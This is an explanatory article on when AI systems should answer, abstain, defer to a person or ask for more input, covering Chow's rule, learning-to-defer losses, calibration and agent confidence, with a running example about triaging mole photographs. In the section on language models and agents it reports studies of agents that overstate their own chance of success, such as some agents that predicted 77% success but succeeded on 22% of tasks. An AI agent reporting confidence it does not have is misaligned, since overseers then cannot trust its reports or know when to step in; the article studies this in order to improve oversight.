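# When AI Systems Escalate to Humans: Selective Prediction, Learning to Defer and Requests for Input

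## What a system can do when it is unsure

Escalation occurs whenever a person becomes involved in a decision that an AI system was handling. The person may take over the decision, or may supply one missing fact and leave the rest to the system. Research on when a machine should withhold an answer dates back to at least 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and refusals in pattern recognition. The subject now goes by several names, including selective prediction, learning to defer and human oversight.

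People work slowly, and few are available. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and machines, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can check every output, and that the usual remedy is to let the machine call in a person. But Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. So it matters how much a system can reduce the human effort it requests before its decisions get worse.

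### One photograph, four actions

A patient with a history of melanoma photographs a new mole at home and sends in the picture, which is blurred. An AI system sorts moles into those that look harmless and those that need attention, and its estimated chance of being right about this one is low. The system has four options.

| Action | Who decides | What the person supplies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
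| Answer | The system | Nothing | Nothing, unless the answer is wrong |
| Abstain (decline to answer) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Delay, and whatever happens next |
| Defer | The specialist | A full reading, which becomes the final answer | The specialist's time, plus the specialist's errors |
| Request input (here, a retake) | The system | A sharper photograph | A little of the patient's time, plus the system's errors on the new picture |

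Ruggieri and Pugnana's 2025 survey, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, opens with the example of a doctor who has contradictory test results. The doctor may withhold a diagnosis, order new tests or consult colleagues, and an unsure system has much the same options.

When a system abstains, the photograph still needs an answer from somebody, but the mathematics of abstention mostly leaves that person out. The basic model that Punzi and colleagues set out assigns a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and a fixed penalty to abstaining, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that people whose cases a system rejects may wait longer for a decision or get none. Deferral, by contrast, specifies who decides next. In the standard set-up that *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes, the expert's answer is used unchanged, and the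 total penalty is the sum of the penalties for any error and for consulting the expert.

In an invented example, a wrong answer costs 100 units, a specialist's reading costs 10 and a retake costs 1. The specialist errs on 2% of cases, and the system errs on 4% after a good retake. Once errors are counted, deferring costs 12 units on average and a retake costs 5, but the retake produces twice as many wrong answers. Whether the retake is the better choice depends on whether 100 units covers the full harm of a wrong answer.

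It may not, because a single penalty for all errors treats a missed melanoma the same as a needless trip to the clinic. Systems and specialists differ in which of these errors they make. Britain's National Health Service has a system of roughly this kind, the Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), which assesses skin lesions that family doctors refer as urgent. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which evaluates treatments and devices for the service, allows DERM's use under conditions. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the permission runs for three years while researchers gather more evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

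*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers DERM's first three months of referrals in a hospital department in North West England. DERM caught 95.3% of the cancers, while dermatologists caught 88.5%. But only 46.5% of the lesions DERM flagged were cancers, compared with 62.1% of those the dermatologists flagged. Because DERM missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, which of the two did better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The specialist in the running example makes mistakes too, because a model that treats the person as always right would overstate the benefit of deferring.

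The penalty of 1 for a retake is also optimistic, because it assumes that a usable picture comes back. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* (Reilly, Contstable and colleagues, 2021) reports on a British trial in which melanoma patients photographed worrying spots with a tablet. A specialist nurse, not an AI system, reviewed the pictures. The nurse found 118 of 188 photographs blurred and asked for new ones 109 times, according to the paper's table (its text gives 111). Patients sent them 48 times. The new pictures let the nurse settle 28 concerns remotely, about one for every four requests.

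*Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a literature review, cites studies in which roughly 10% to 40% of the photographs patients submitted were of low quality. In general practice, a poor photograph will probably lead to an unnecessary referral, according to *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies*.

### Confidence, coverage and the price of a person

A system's confidence is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely its answer is to be right. For a classifier, this is usually the probability it assigns to its top answer. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise.

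A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives a confidence of 0.8 on each of a hundred photographs, about eighty of its answers are right, and the average loss from answering is 20 units per photograph, using the values above. If only sixty are right, the average loss is 40 units, and any rule that weighs the score against those values will let the system answer too often. An uncalibrated score is still useful if it ranks riskier cases below safer ones, because an operator can send the lowest-scoring tenth to a person without knowing how often answers scored 0.8 are right.

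Two measures describe what a threshold does. Suppose that 1,000 photographs arrive and the system decides 800 of them without a person, 24 wrongly. Its coverage, the share of cases that it decides without a person, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, is 24 in 800, or 3%. Ruggieri and Pugnana write *g(x)* = 1 when the system answers and 0 when it does not, which gives

coverage = E[*g(X)*]

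selective risk = E[*ℓ(f(X), Y)* · *g(X)*] / E[*g(X)*]

where E is the average over cases, *f(X)* is the system's answer, *Y* is the truth and *ℓ* is the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The 200 photographs that the system left unanswered do not enter the selective risk at all, so a low figure is compatible with any outcome for those patients. In the extreme case, which Punzi and colleagues mention, a system rejects everything and never makes a mistake.

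To prevent this, designers penalize the system for involving a person or cap how often it can do so. A penalty has to be large enough to change the system's behavior. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained classifiers that could hand cases to a human expert. When the penalty for deferring was below 0.05, the system handed over every case.

A cap of this sort is an escalation budget, an upper limit on the share of cases that may involve a person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its method, citing emergency physicians, who already have heavy workloads and frequent interruptions. With a budget of 10%, the system that leaves 200 of its 1,000 photographs to people is over by 100. A retake also counts against the budget, and does not count towards coverage, because a person has to act before the system makes the final decision.

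A stricter aim is complementarity, where person and system together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above a person taking over when the system fails or catching its errors. In the running example, the specialist alone errs on 2% of cases, so the pair would have to err on fewer. A clinic that retook every blurred picture and accepted 4% errors would save money without reaching complementarity. It might reasonably choose to do so, but it should know that its error rate is higher than the specialist's alone.

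### Two sources of doubt

A low confidence score does not show where the doubt comes from, and the choice between deferring and asking depends heavily on that.

A system may be unsure because of its input. If blur has hidden the border of a mole in a photograph, no amount of training would let the system recover it. The input may also lack a relevant fact. Pugnana and colleagues cite physicians who, when they judge a case of acute gastrointestinal bleeding, consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which the nine-variable risk score leaves out. A system may also be unsure because of limits in the model, as when a photograph is sharp but shows a kind of lesion that was rare in the training data.

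Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the case itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Ruggieri and Pugnana follow the convention of calling the first irreducible and the second reducible. That convention suits a researcher who has fixed inputs and can improve the model. In a clinic, nearly the reverse is true, because the patient can take another photograph but nobody will retrain the model before the patient needs an answer.

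Lemmer and Corso (2021), in *IMPROVE Visiolinguistic Performance with Re-Query*, measured how much a new input could reduce a model's error. The task was to find an object in a picture from a person's description of it, and the dataset held several descriptions of each object. With a description picked at random, one of their two models, MAttNet, found the right object 77.0% of the time on the validation set. With the best description of each object in the dataset, it would have reached 85.6%, removing 8.6 of the 23 percentage points of error. This is an upper bound, because the best description can only be identified in hindsight. Rephrasing could not have removed a further 9.9 points, because the model's detector had missed those objects altogether.

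The boundary is blurry, though. Lemmer and Corso's *Evaluating and Improving Interactions with Hazy Oracles* (2021), another version of the same work, shows a picture in which "left banana" is a clear description, but the model still picks the wrong object. A different description leads it to the right one, even though the fault was in the model's understanding of language.

If the system is unsure about the mole because the picture is blurred, there is good reason to ask for a new one. The specialist could also look at the blurred picture, and might do better with it than the system. *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, a review, notes that people easily ignore blur and surgical markings that make AI predictions worse. But clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies* said patients' pictures were often too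 poor for them to decide easily, and one described a poor picture that led to an unnecessary clinic visit.

Uncertainty that comes from the model favours deferral over another measurement. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a healthcare system that withheld predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. A second measurement would not have helped, because the patients would still have been outside the age range the model was trained on. For some skin lesions, neither deferral nor another measurement is enough. A teledermatologist in the interview study thought some lesions were impossible to assess adequately from a distance, and two clinicians missed being able to feel the skin's texture and see how the lesion responds when the skin moves. These patients need an in-person examination, which costs more than having a photograph read.

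A system that asks for retakes therefore needs to estimate what is wrong with the picture, as well as its own confidence. Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, trained a network on 26,635 photographs to identify the flaw: framing, lighting, blur, low resolution or distance. Telling the patient what the flaw is also lets them correct it, whereas just asking for another photograph may produce the same flaw again.

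### What "deferral" means in different papers

The field has no settled vocabulary, and the same word can describe opposite arrangements. In Lemmer and Corso's "deferred inference", the system postpones its answer, asks the person to rephrase, and then decides for itself. The version of their work with the objects and descriptions above calls the same step a "re-query". *Human Centered Deferred Inference* keeps the older phrase and defines it as "soliciting additional human input when uncertain". In *PACT* (2026), a robot learns when to ask clarifying questions through a learning-to-defer objective. The paper calls this deferring to the human, although the robot carries on with the task afterwards.

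The opposite confusion also occurs. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), "ask" means handing the question to a human expert, whose answer the method treats as always correct. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), the person defers to the AI. The expert in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* may be a human or another model, so there may be no person involved. The reliable test is who gives the final answer. A case is a deferral if the person's answer is final, and a request for input if the system answers after hearing from the person. A request that changes what the system can observe, such as a retake, is an observation request.

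### Four views and four questions

Researchers disagree about what should trigger each action. One view is that low confidence alone should, as in Chow's rule, under which a system declines when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining. Learning to defer also takes into account the person's expected accuracy, and trains the system on a deferral loss that counts its errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. A third view is that the system should ask for information, or for a better look at the case, and still make the decision itself. A fourth is that people should set the triggers in advance. For example, *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, a commentary by Daly, the head of DERM's maker, reports that under the guidance a dermatologist should review patients with the two darkest skin types after DERM's assessment. The dispute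 is over whether systems ask when they should, whether people do better on the cases they receive, whether a request is less of a burden than a deferral, and what happens when many requests reach one person.

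## The view that low confidence should decide

Selective prediction needs only a finished model, a confidence score and a threshold. Nobody has to retrain the model or collect data on how well the specialists do. If the specialists are overloaded, an operator can lower the threshold so that the system keeps more cases.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) makes this case for software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina, pixel by pixel. Maganti set the thresholds using validation images, without modelling the human expert. The best pairing of score and rule set aside 25% of the pixels for a reviewer and cut the error rate on the rest by about 80%. A poor pairing achieved less than a third of that reduction with the same model and images, so the choice of score matters a great deal.

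### Chow's rule

Chow's rule gives the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the system's answer about a mole is right. With the running example's prices (100 units for a wrong answer, 10 for a specialist's reading) and a specialist who never errs,

expected cost of answering = 100 × (1 − *p*)

expected cost of escalating = 10

Escalating is cheaper when the chance of error, 1 − *p*, exceeds 10/100, so the system should answer at a confidence of 0.93 and escalate at 0.85. Because the average cost is the mean of the costs for each photograph, choosing the cheaper action each time minimizes it. Counting the specialist's 2% error rate raises the threshold from 10% to 12%.

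The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule in terms of conditional risk, the average loss expected for a given input. Suppose a missed melanoma is a loss of 100 units, a needless trip to the clinic is a loss of 20, and consulting a specialist who is never wrong is a loss of 10. If the chance of melanoma is *m*, calling the mole harmless has an expected loss of 100*m*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 20(1 − *m*). Consulting the specialist has the lowest expected loss when *m* is between 0.1 and 0.5. Below that range the system should reassure the patient, and above it the system should flag the mole without consulting the specialist.

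*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the standard objection to this derivation, which is that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which nobody does, and that the error costs are usually unknown too. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) answers part of this with the point that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, so a system that confuses 0.93 with 0.99 still acts correctly. Mistakes near the threshold also do little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good there. The harmful mistakes are large ones, such as a confidence of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.5.

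Chow also related the threshold to the number of errors. At a threshold of 10%, the system has a 10% chance of being wrong about the next photograph it would escalate, so escalating ten more like it removes one error on average. At a threshold of 2%, removing one error takes fifty photographs. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) plots this relation and describes the diminishing returns.

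Some operators have a fixed number of reviewers and no agreed measure of how much an error matters. For them, Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use an escalation budget instead of that measure. They assume calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. Reviewing a yes-or-no case then prevents min(*m*, 1 − *m*) errors on average, where *m* is now the probability of "yes". This is largest when *m* is 0.5, so reviewing the cases closest to 0.5 prevents the most errors. If the goal is F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms, the best cutoff for answering "yes" is at or below 0.5, and the band of cases worth reviewing may be lopsided.

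### Drawing the curve and setting the threshold

A risk–coverage curve shows a model's error rate at every confidence threshold. To draw it, an operator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time and plots the error rate among the accepted answers against the share accepted. The right-hand end of the curve is the model's overall error rate. The curve is roughly flat if the confidence score is useless, while a good score keeps it close to zero for much of its length.

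The same model can have very different curves under different scores. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's words with self-verification, in which the model judges its own answer. With Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, self-verification cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. An operator who tolerates 10% errors could accept 0.9% of the answers under the likelihood score and 46.3% under self-verification. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-verification cut the error rate at 80% coverage by less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summing the log-likelihoods lowered it further, to 37.5%. An operator therefore has to draw the curve for the task in question.

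The usual way to set the threshold is to pick the lowest one that keeps the error rate within a limit on held-out cases, which played no part in training. This is simple but optimistic, because the chosen threshold may have met the limit partly by luck. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the error rate on the held-out cases from the true rate in deployment, and gives a certificate that bounds the true rate.

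Suppose a system accepts 100 held-out photographs and gets every one right. A system with a true error rate of 3% would do this about one time in twenty, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 3%. If the operator tries many thresholds on the same data, the bound needs a further margin. A guarantee therefore requires either more labelled cases or lower coverage, which means more work for people.

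Guarantees also differ in strength. Some hold only on average over the held-out samples an operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a setting that breaks the limit. Others hold with a chosen probability. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) tests a method of each kind on image segmentation, with a target of breaking the limit at most 20% of the time. Only the one with the stronger guarantee met this target. Huang also uses a guarantee to decide which inputs a small model may handle without a larger one. That guarantee covers agreement with the larger model, so it does not protect against the larger model's mistakes.

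### What the withheld answers contain

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) gives figures on where the human work goes. The model reads reports of randomized trials for people who write systematic reviews. Each question names a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and the model classifies the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not significantly different. Of its 1,218 answers on the test set, 89 (7.31%) were wrong.

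The 975 most confident answers contained 25 errors, or 2.6%. The other 243 must have contained 64 errors and 179 right answers. A reviewer who checked all 243 would find 72% of the errors by reading only 20% of the answers. But in 74% of those checks, the reviewer would just confirm that the model's answer was right.

Li also reports that the 427 most confident answers contained no errors. With the prices from the running example and a reader who never makes mistakes, the options compare as follows.

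| Answers that a person checks | Checks | Errors left | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89 | 8,900 |
| The least confident 20% | 243 | 25 | 4,930 |
| All but the 427 most confident | 791 | 0 | 7,910 |
| All | 1,218 | 0 | 12,180 |

Going from the second row to the third removes 25 more errors but takes 548 more checks, or about 22 per error. At 10 units a check, the extra checks are worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 220 units. In the least confident fifth, removing an error takes fewer than four checks.

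Chow's rule works as intended here, even though 179 of the checks change nothing. More than a quarter of the withheld answers were wrong, nobody could have known which ones, and a check is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds one in ten. A better score could reduce the number of checks, since a perfect ranking would put all 89 errors at the bottom of the list and a person could stop after 89. The reader in the table is hypothetical, though, because Li's deferral sends questions to a larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, rather than to a person.

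### Confidence in language models and agents

Li's model assigned a probability to each of three possible answers. A general-purpose language model produces free text, and its confidence may be estimated from the probabilities of its words, a number it outputs when prompted, or its internal activity.

Calibration varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar accuracy, at 74.5% and 76.0%, but their gaps were 14.1 and 6.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a gap of 34.4 points, and a human tester had the smallest gap.

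A model can also abstain based on its confidence without an explicit threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. The model's confidence, measured from its answer probabilities, was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as question difficulty or the other factors tested.

Confidence is harder to estimate for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points out that errors compound and that outside tools add uncertainty. Its method estimates confidence from the whole course of a task. Agents also tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Prompting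 a model to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several confidence scores for coding agents in nine combinations of model and task. It used AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores from word probabilities ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The better of two scores read from the model's internal activity ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, but an operator needs access to the model's internals to use such a score.

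Their results also show why good calibration is not enough. For one model on Python tasks, the word-probability score had a calibration error of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. It apparently gave almost every task the model's average success rate of 36%, which is accurate on average but useless for choosing which tasks a person should see.

### Escalating partway through a task

An agent can also escalate partway through a task, which avoids completing work that is going to fail. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the timing as an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision-maker must choose when to stop gathering evidence and act. A "junior" model works in steps and keeps an estimate, *b*, of its chance of finishing correctly. At any step it can hand the task to a stronger "senior" model, which is right with probability *q*. There is a penalty of *γ* for a handover,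 *κ* for each further step by the junior, and *L* for a wrong final answer.

At the last step there is nothing more to learn. Handing over costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average and answering costs (1 − *b*)*L*, so the junior should hand over when

*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L*

With a faultless senior, a handover cost of 10 and an error cost of 100, the threshold is 0.9, exactly as in Chow's rule.

Before the last step, waiting has value because one more step may settle the doubt with little effort. Shaikh calculates the threshold for each step by working backwards from the last. In a simulation where each step carried a small penalty, the thresholds stayed below 0.1 until the end, then jumped to 0.75. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. A simpler rule, which compares only handing over now with finishing alone, handed over 68%, mostly at the first step, and got 93.4% right.

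Shaikh's main result concerns bad estimates. Under the simpler rule, the extra cost of acting on an estimate *b̂* in place of the true chance *b* is at most *L* times the average gap between them:

extra cost ≤ *L* · E|*b* − *b̂*|

If the estimates are off by 0.05 on average and an error costs 100 units, the loss is at most 5 units per task, half the price of a specialist's reading. Shaikh concludes that effort is better spent on calibration than on a cleverer rule.

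A small test on 257 programming tasks gives some support for escalating early. The junior model alone solved 62.3%. With handovers to a larger model, the success rate rose to 74.7%, and the two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior did alone, because failing attempts ended early. The test used one fixed threshold rather than the optimal schedule. If a person replaced the larger model, the comparison would also have to count the time they need to understand half-finished work.

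It is less clear that agents have usable estimates early in long tasks. In Shaikh's test, the AUROC of the estimate rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end, so an early handover relies on the least reliable estimates. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence during a task predicted the outcome only weakly, though better for coding than for online research. It suggests that this difference arises because a coding agent's commands change the machine and are hard to undo, while a research agent can drop a poor line of search and start another.

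Training can make an agent's confidence somewhat more reliable. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its attempt. In a simulated household environment, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This is enough to justify escalating some tasks at the outset, but it is weaker support for interrupting a person halfway through.

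### Confident errors and changing data

A confidence threshold doesn't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence, so a reviewer who relies on it never sees them. Li's 25 remaining errors are of this kind. Shaikh simulated the problem by giving some failing tasks the signals of successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A falling escalation rate can therefore mean that the system has become less accurate.

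Maganti found that temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw scores by one fitted number, did not improve the choice of pixels for review, although calibrating the score is the usual remedy. Maganti and Shaikh seem to disagree because they have different rules in mind. Calibration matters for a threshold that weighs errors against referrals, such as Chow's, but sending a fixed share of cases to a person depends only on their ranking, which rescaling doesn't change. Neither approach can catch an error that ranks among the safest answers. To catch such errors, the system needs a separate source of evidence, and Shaikh suggests checking whether a different model agrees.

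Even a certified threshold chosen on last year's cases may not suit this year's, because the data can change. Li's model was well calibrated on its test set, with an error of 0.017, but Li did not measure calibration on other kinds of document. When Li swapped the treatment and the comparison in each question, which should reverse every "increased" or "decreased" answer, the model reversed only 67% of them. Maganti's results are more encouraging, because the AUROC of the uncertainty score for spotting errors stayed above 0.83 on two other collections of retinal photographs, even though the tracing got worse.

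*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a condition that separates such cases. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate on average than everything above it. Suppose that answers scored above 0.8 are right 90% of the time and answers between 0.7 and 0.8 are right 95% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 then discards the more accurate answers. An operator can check for such inversions on held-out data before relying on a threshold.

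Whether the condition holds depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Doku predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For new users, where the problem was missing data, setting aside the least certain 25% of predictions steadily reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the test ratings came from a later period, setting aside 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than not abstaining. A long record of old ratings is little help in predicting tastes that have since changed. Disagreement among five copies of the model, trained from different starting points, was a better guide and reduced the error to 1.001.

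Even when the condition is met, people may still have to review most cases. Doku also used a model to assign 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and accuracy rose with each increase in the confidence threshold. But the model was right only 35% of the time overall, and to reach 86% accuracy on the cases it kept, it had to leave 92% for manual review.

### The missing second decision-maker

Selective prediction gives little guidance on who should decide next. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never err, and the costs in the table above rest on the same assumption. When Li passed the 20% of questions on which the small model was least confident to Gemma 4 31B, combined accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 92.7% for the small model alone. By subtraction, the larger model got 76 of those 243 questions wrong and the small one 64. Li reports no interval for the difference, so it may be due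 to chance, but the handover did not visibly improve accuracy. In Shaikh's programming test, the senior model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior had failed.

Both second decision-makers were language models, and people may well fail on different cases. Someone who favours thresholds can also put the specialist's average error rate into the formula, as in the step from 10% to 12% above. That correction is reasonable if the specialist does about equally well on all cases. But if the specialist also misjudges the blurred and unusual moles that the system gets wrong, the average understates the specialist's error rate on those cases. Checking for this requires data on human performance, which selective prediction was meant to work without.

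## The view that the person's expected accuracy should decide

A confidence threshold sends a person the cases that are hardest for the system, and some of those are just as hard for the person. To extend the invented example, suppose a clinic receives 100 blurred photographs and 100 sharp photographs of a rare kind of lesion. The loss is still 100 units for an error and 10 for a specialist's reading.

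| Photographs | System's errors | Specialist's errors | Cost if the system answers | Cost if the specialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred | 20 | 15 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 rare lesions | 18 | 3 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

Chow's rule with the 12% threshold defers all 200 photographs, for a total loss of 3,800 units. Deferring only the rare lesions would reduce the loss to 3,300. The gap widens if the specialist has time for only 100 photographs. The system is less confident about the blurred ones, so a threshold defers those and leaves 33 errors in total. Deferring the rare lesions instead would leave 23.

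Learning to defer instead compares the system and the specialist on each case. According to Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to address this weakness of thresholds.

### The deferral loss and its best rule

As before, *f(x)* is the system's answer to case *x* and *Y* is the truth. Let *M* be the person's answer, and let *r(x)* be 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers. The function *r* is the "rejector". If an error counts as 1 and asking the person costs *c*, the deferral loss is

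L(*f*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r(X)*) · 1{*f(X)* ≠ *Y*} + *r(X)* · (1{*M* ≠ *Y*} + *c*) ]

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term covers the cases that the system keeps, and the second covers those it passes on, including the cost of asking.

The best rule follows by looking at one case at a time. Write *s(x)* for the system's chance of error on case *x*, and *e(x)* for the person's. Answering has an expected loss of *s(x)* and deferring has an expected loss of *e(x)* + *c*. As with Chow's rule, taking the smaller loss each time minimizes the average, so the system should defer when

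*s(x)* − *e(x)* > *c*

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this for the case where consulting the person carries no penalty. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) added a penalty for deferring in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*

In the running example, *c* is 10/100, or 0.1. If the specialist errs on 2% of every kind of photograph, the threshold rises from 10% to 12%. But if the specialist errs on 15% of blurred photographs, the system should defer a blurred one only when its own chance of error exceeds 25%. For the rare lesions, the threshold is 13%.

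The rule is the best only among rules that choose either the person's answer or the system's. Combining the information available to each can do better, and the next view starts from this point. The rule also requires the system to predict the person's accuracy from the information it has. A specialist may have the patient's history as well as the photograph, and the system has to predict from the photograph alone when that history will help.

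### Deferral as an extra class

Researchers can't train a network directly on the deferral loss, because it counts errors. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. A small step doesn't change the error count unless it changes an answer, so the count gives no direction to move in. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the count.

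Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For moles, the network computes three scores, for "harmless", "needs attention" and "defer", and a softmax function converts them into positive shares *p* that add up to 1. The system takes whichever action has the largest share. On a training case with true label *y* and human answer *m*, the loss is

−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(defer)

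The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second rewards a high share for "defer" only if the person got this case right.

In this example, the network is shown a photograph of a melanoma, so the right answer is "needs attention". It currently gives shares of 0.5 to "harmless", 0.3 to "needs attention" and 0.2 to "defer". The table shows the loss and how far one training step moves each score, in multiples of the step size.

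| Specialist's answer | Loss | "Harmless" | "Needs attention" | "Defer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.20 + 1.61 = 2.81 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Wrong | 1.20 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

If the specialist recognized the melanoma, the training step makes both the right answer and deferral more likely. If the specialist missed it, the step makes deferral less likely, and the network must learn to classify the case without the specialist.

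Over many photographs that look alike, these pushes cancel out at a particular set of shares. Let *η*(*y*) be the probability of each label and *q* the probability that the specialist is right. At the minimum of the loss,

*p*(*y*) = *η*(*y*) / (1 + *q*)

*p*(defer) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the specialist is more likely to be right than the system's best answer. If the system's best answer has a 0.85 probability of being right and the specialist has a 0.98 probability, the shares are 0.43 and 0.49, and the system defers. This rule is optimal when there is no penalty for asking. This loss was the first consistent surrogate for problems with more than two classes, meaning that minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the loss it replaces.

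Consistency is guaranteed only with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. With a limited model, another reason to train the classifier and the rejector together is that the classifier can neglect the cases that the person will handle. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with linear models on 200 artificial datasets with two groups of cases and an expert who did well on one group. They compared joint training with training a classifier and a model of the expert separately and letting the more confident of the two decide. Joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average, but only when it gave no weight to fitting the classifier to cases that the expert got right. With full or half weight, it matched separate training. The surrogate is consistent only at full weight, so the consistency guarantee does not cover the setting that improved accuracy.

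Joint training helps less on some real tasks. When classifying tweets for hate speech with a simulated expert, it reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the separately trained pair. The same experiments show that a system can be unfair even when its expert is fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the separately trained pair.

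### Impossible probabilities and hard searches

An operator might want to know how likely the specialist is to be right, for example to adjust the rule when the price of a reading changes. Rearranging the formula for *p*(defer) gives

*q* = *p*(defer) / (1 − *p*(defer))

The extra-class method can put an expert's chance of being right above 1. If the network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, for example, the estimate is 1.5. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew some classes better than others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those estimates at 1, the calibration error was still 7.58%.

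The decisions can still be right, because a share of 0.6 for "defer" leads to deferral even if the probability it implies is wrong. But an operator who wants to compare *s(x)* − *e(x)* with a new price needs accurate estimates of both.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single softmax with a one-vs-all design, which makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class and another for whether the expert will be right. If *g* is the score for that last prediction, the expert's estimated chance of being right is 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The last prediction adds log(1 + exp(−*g*)) to the training loss if the expert was right and log(1 + exp(*g*)) if not. The new loss is also consistent, the calibration error fell to 3.01%, and accuracy was similar or better across their tests. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

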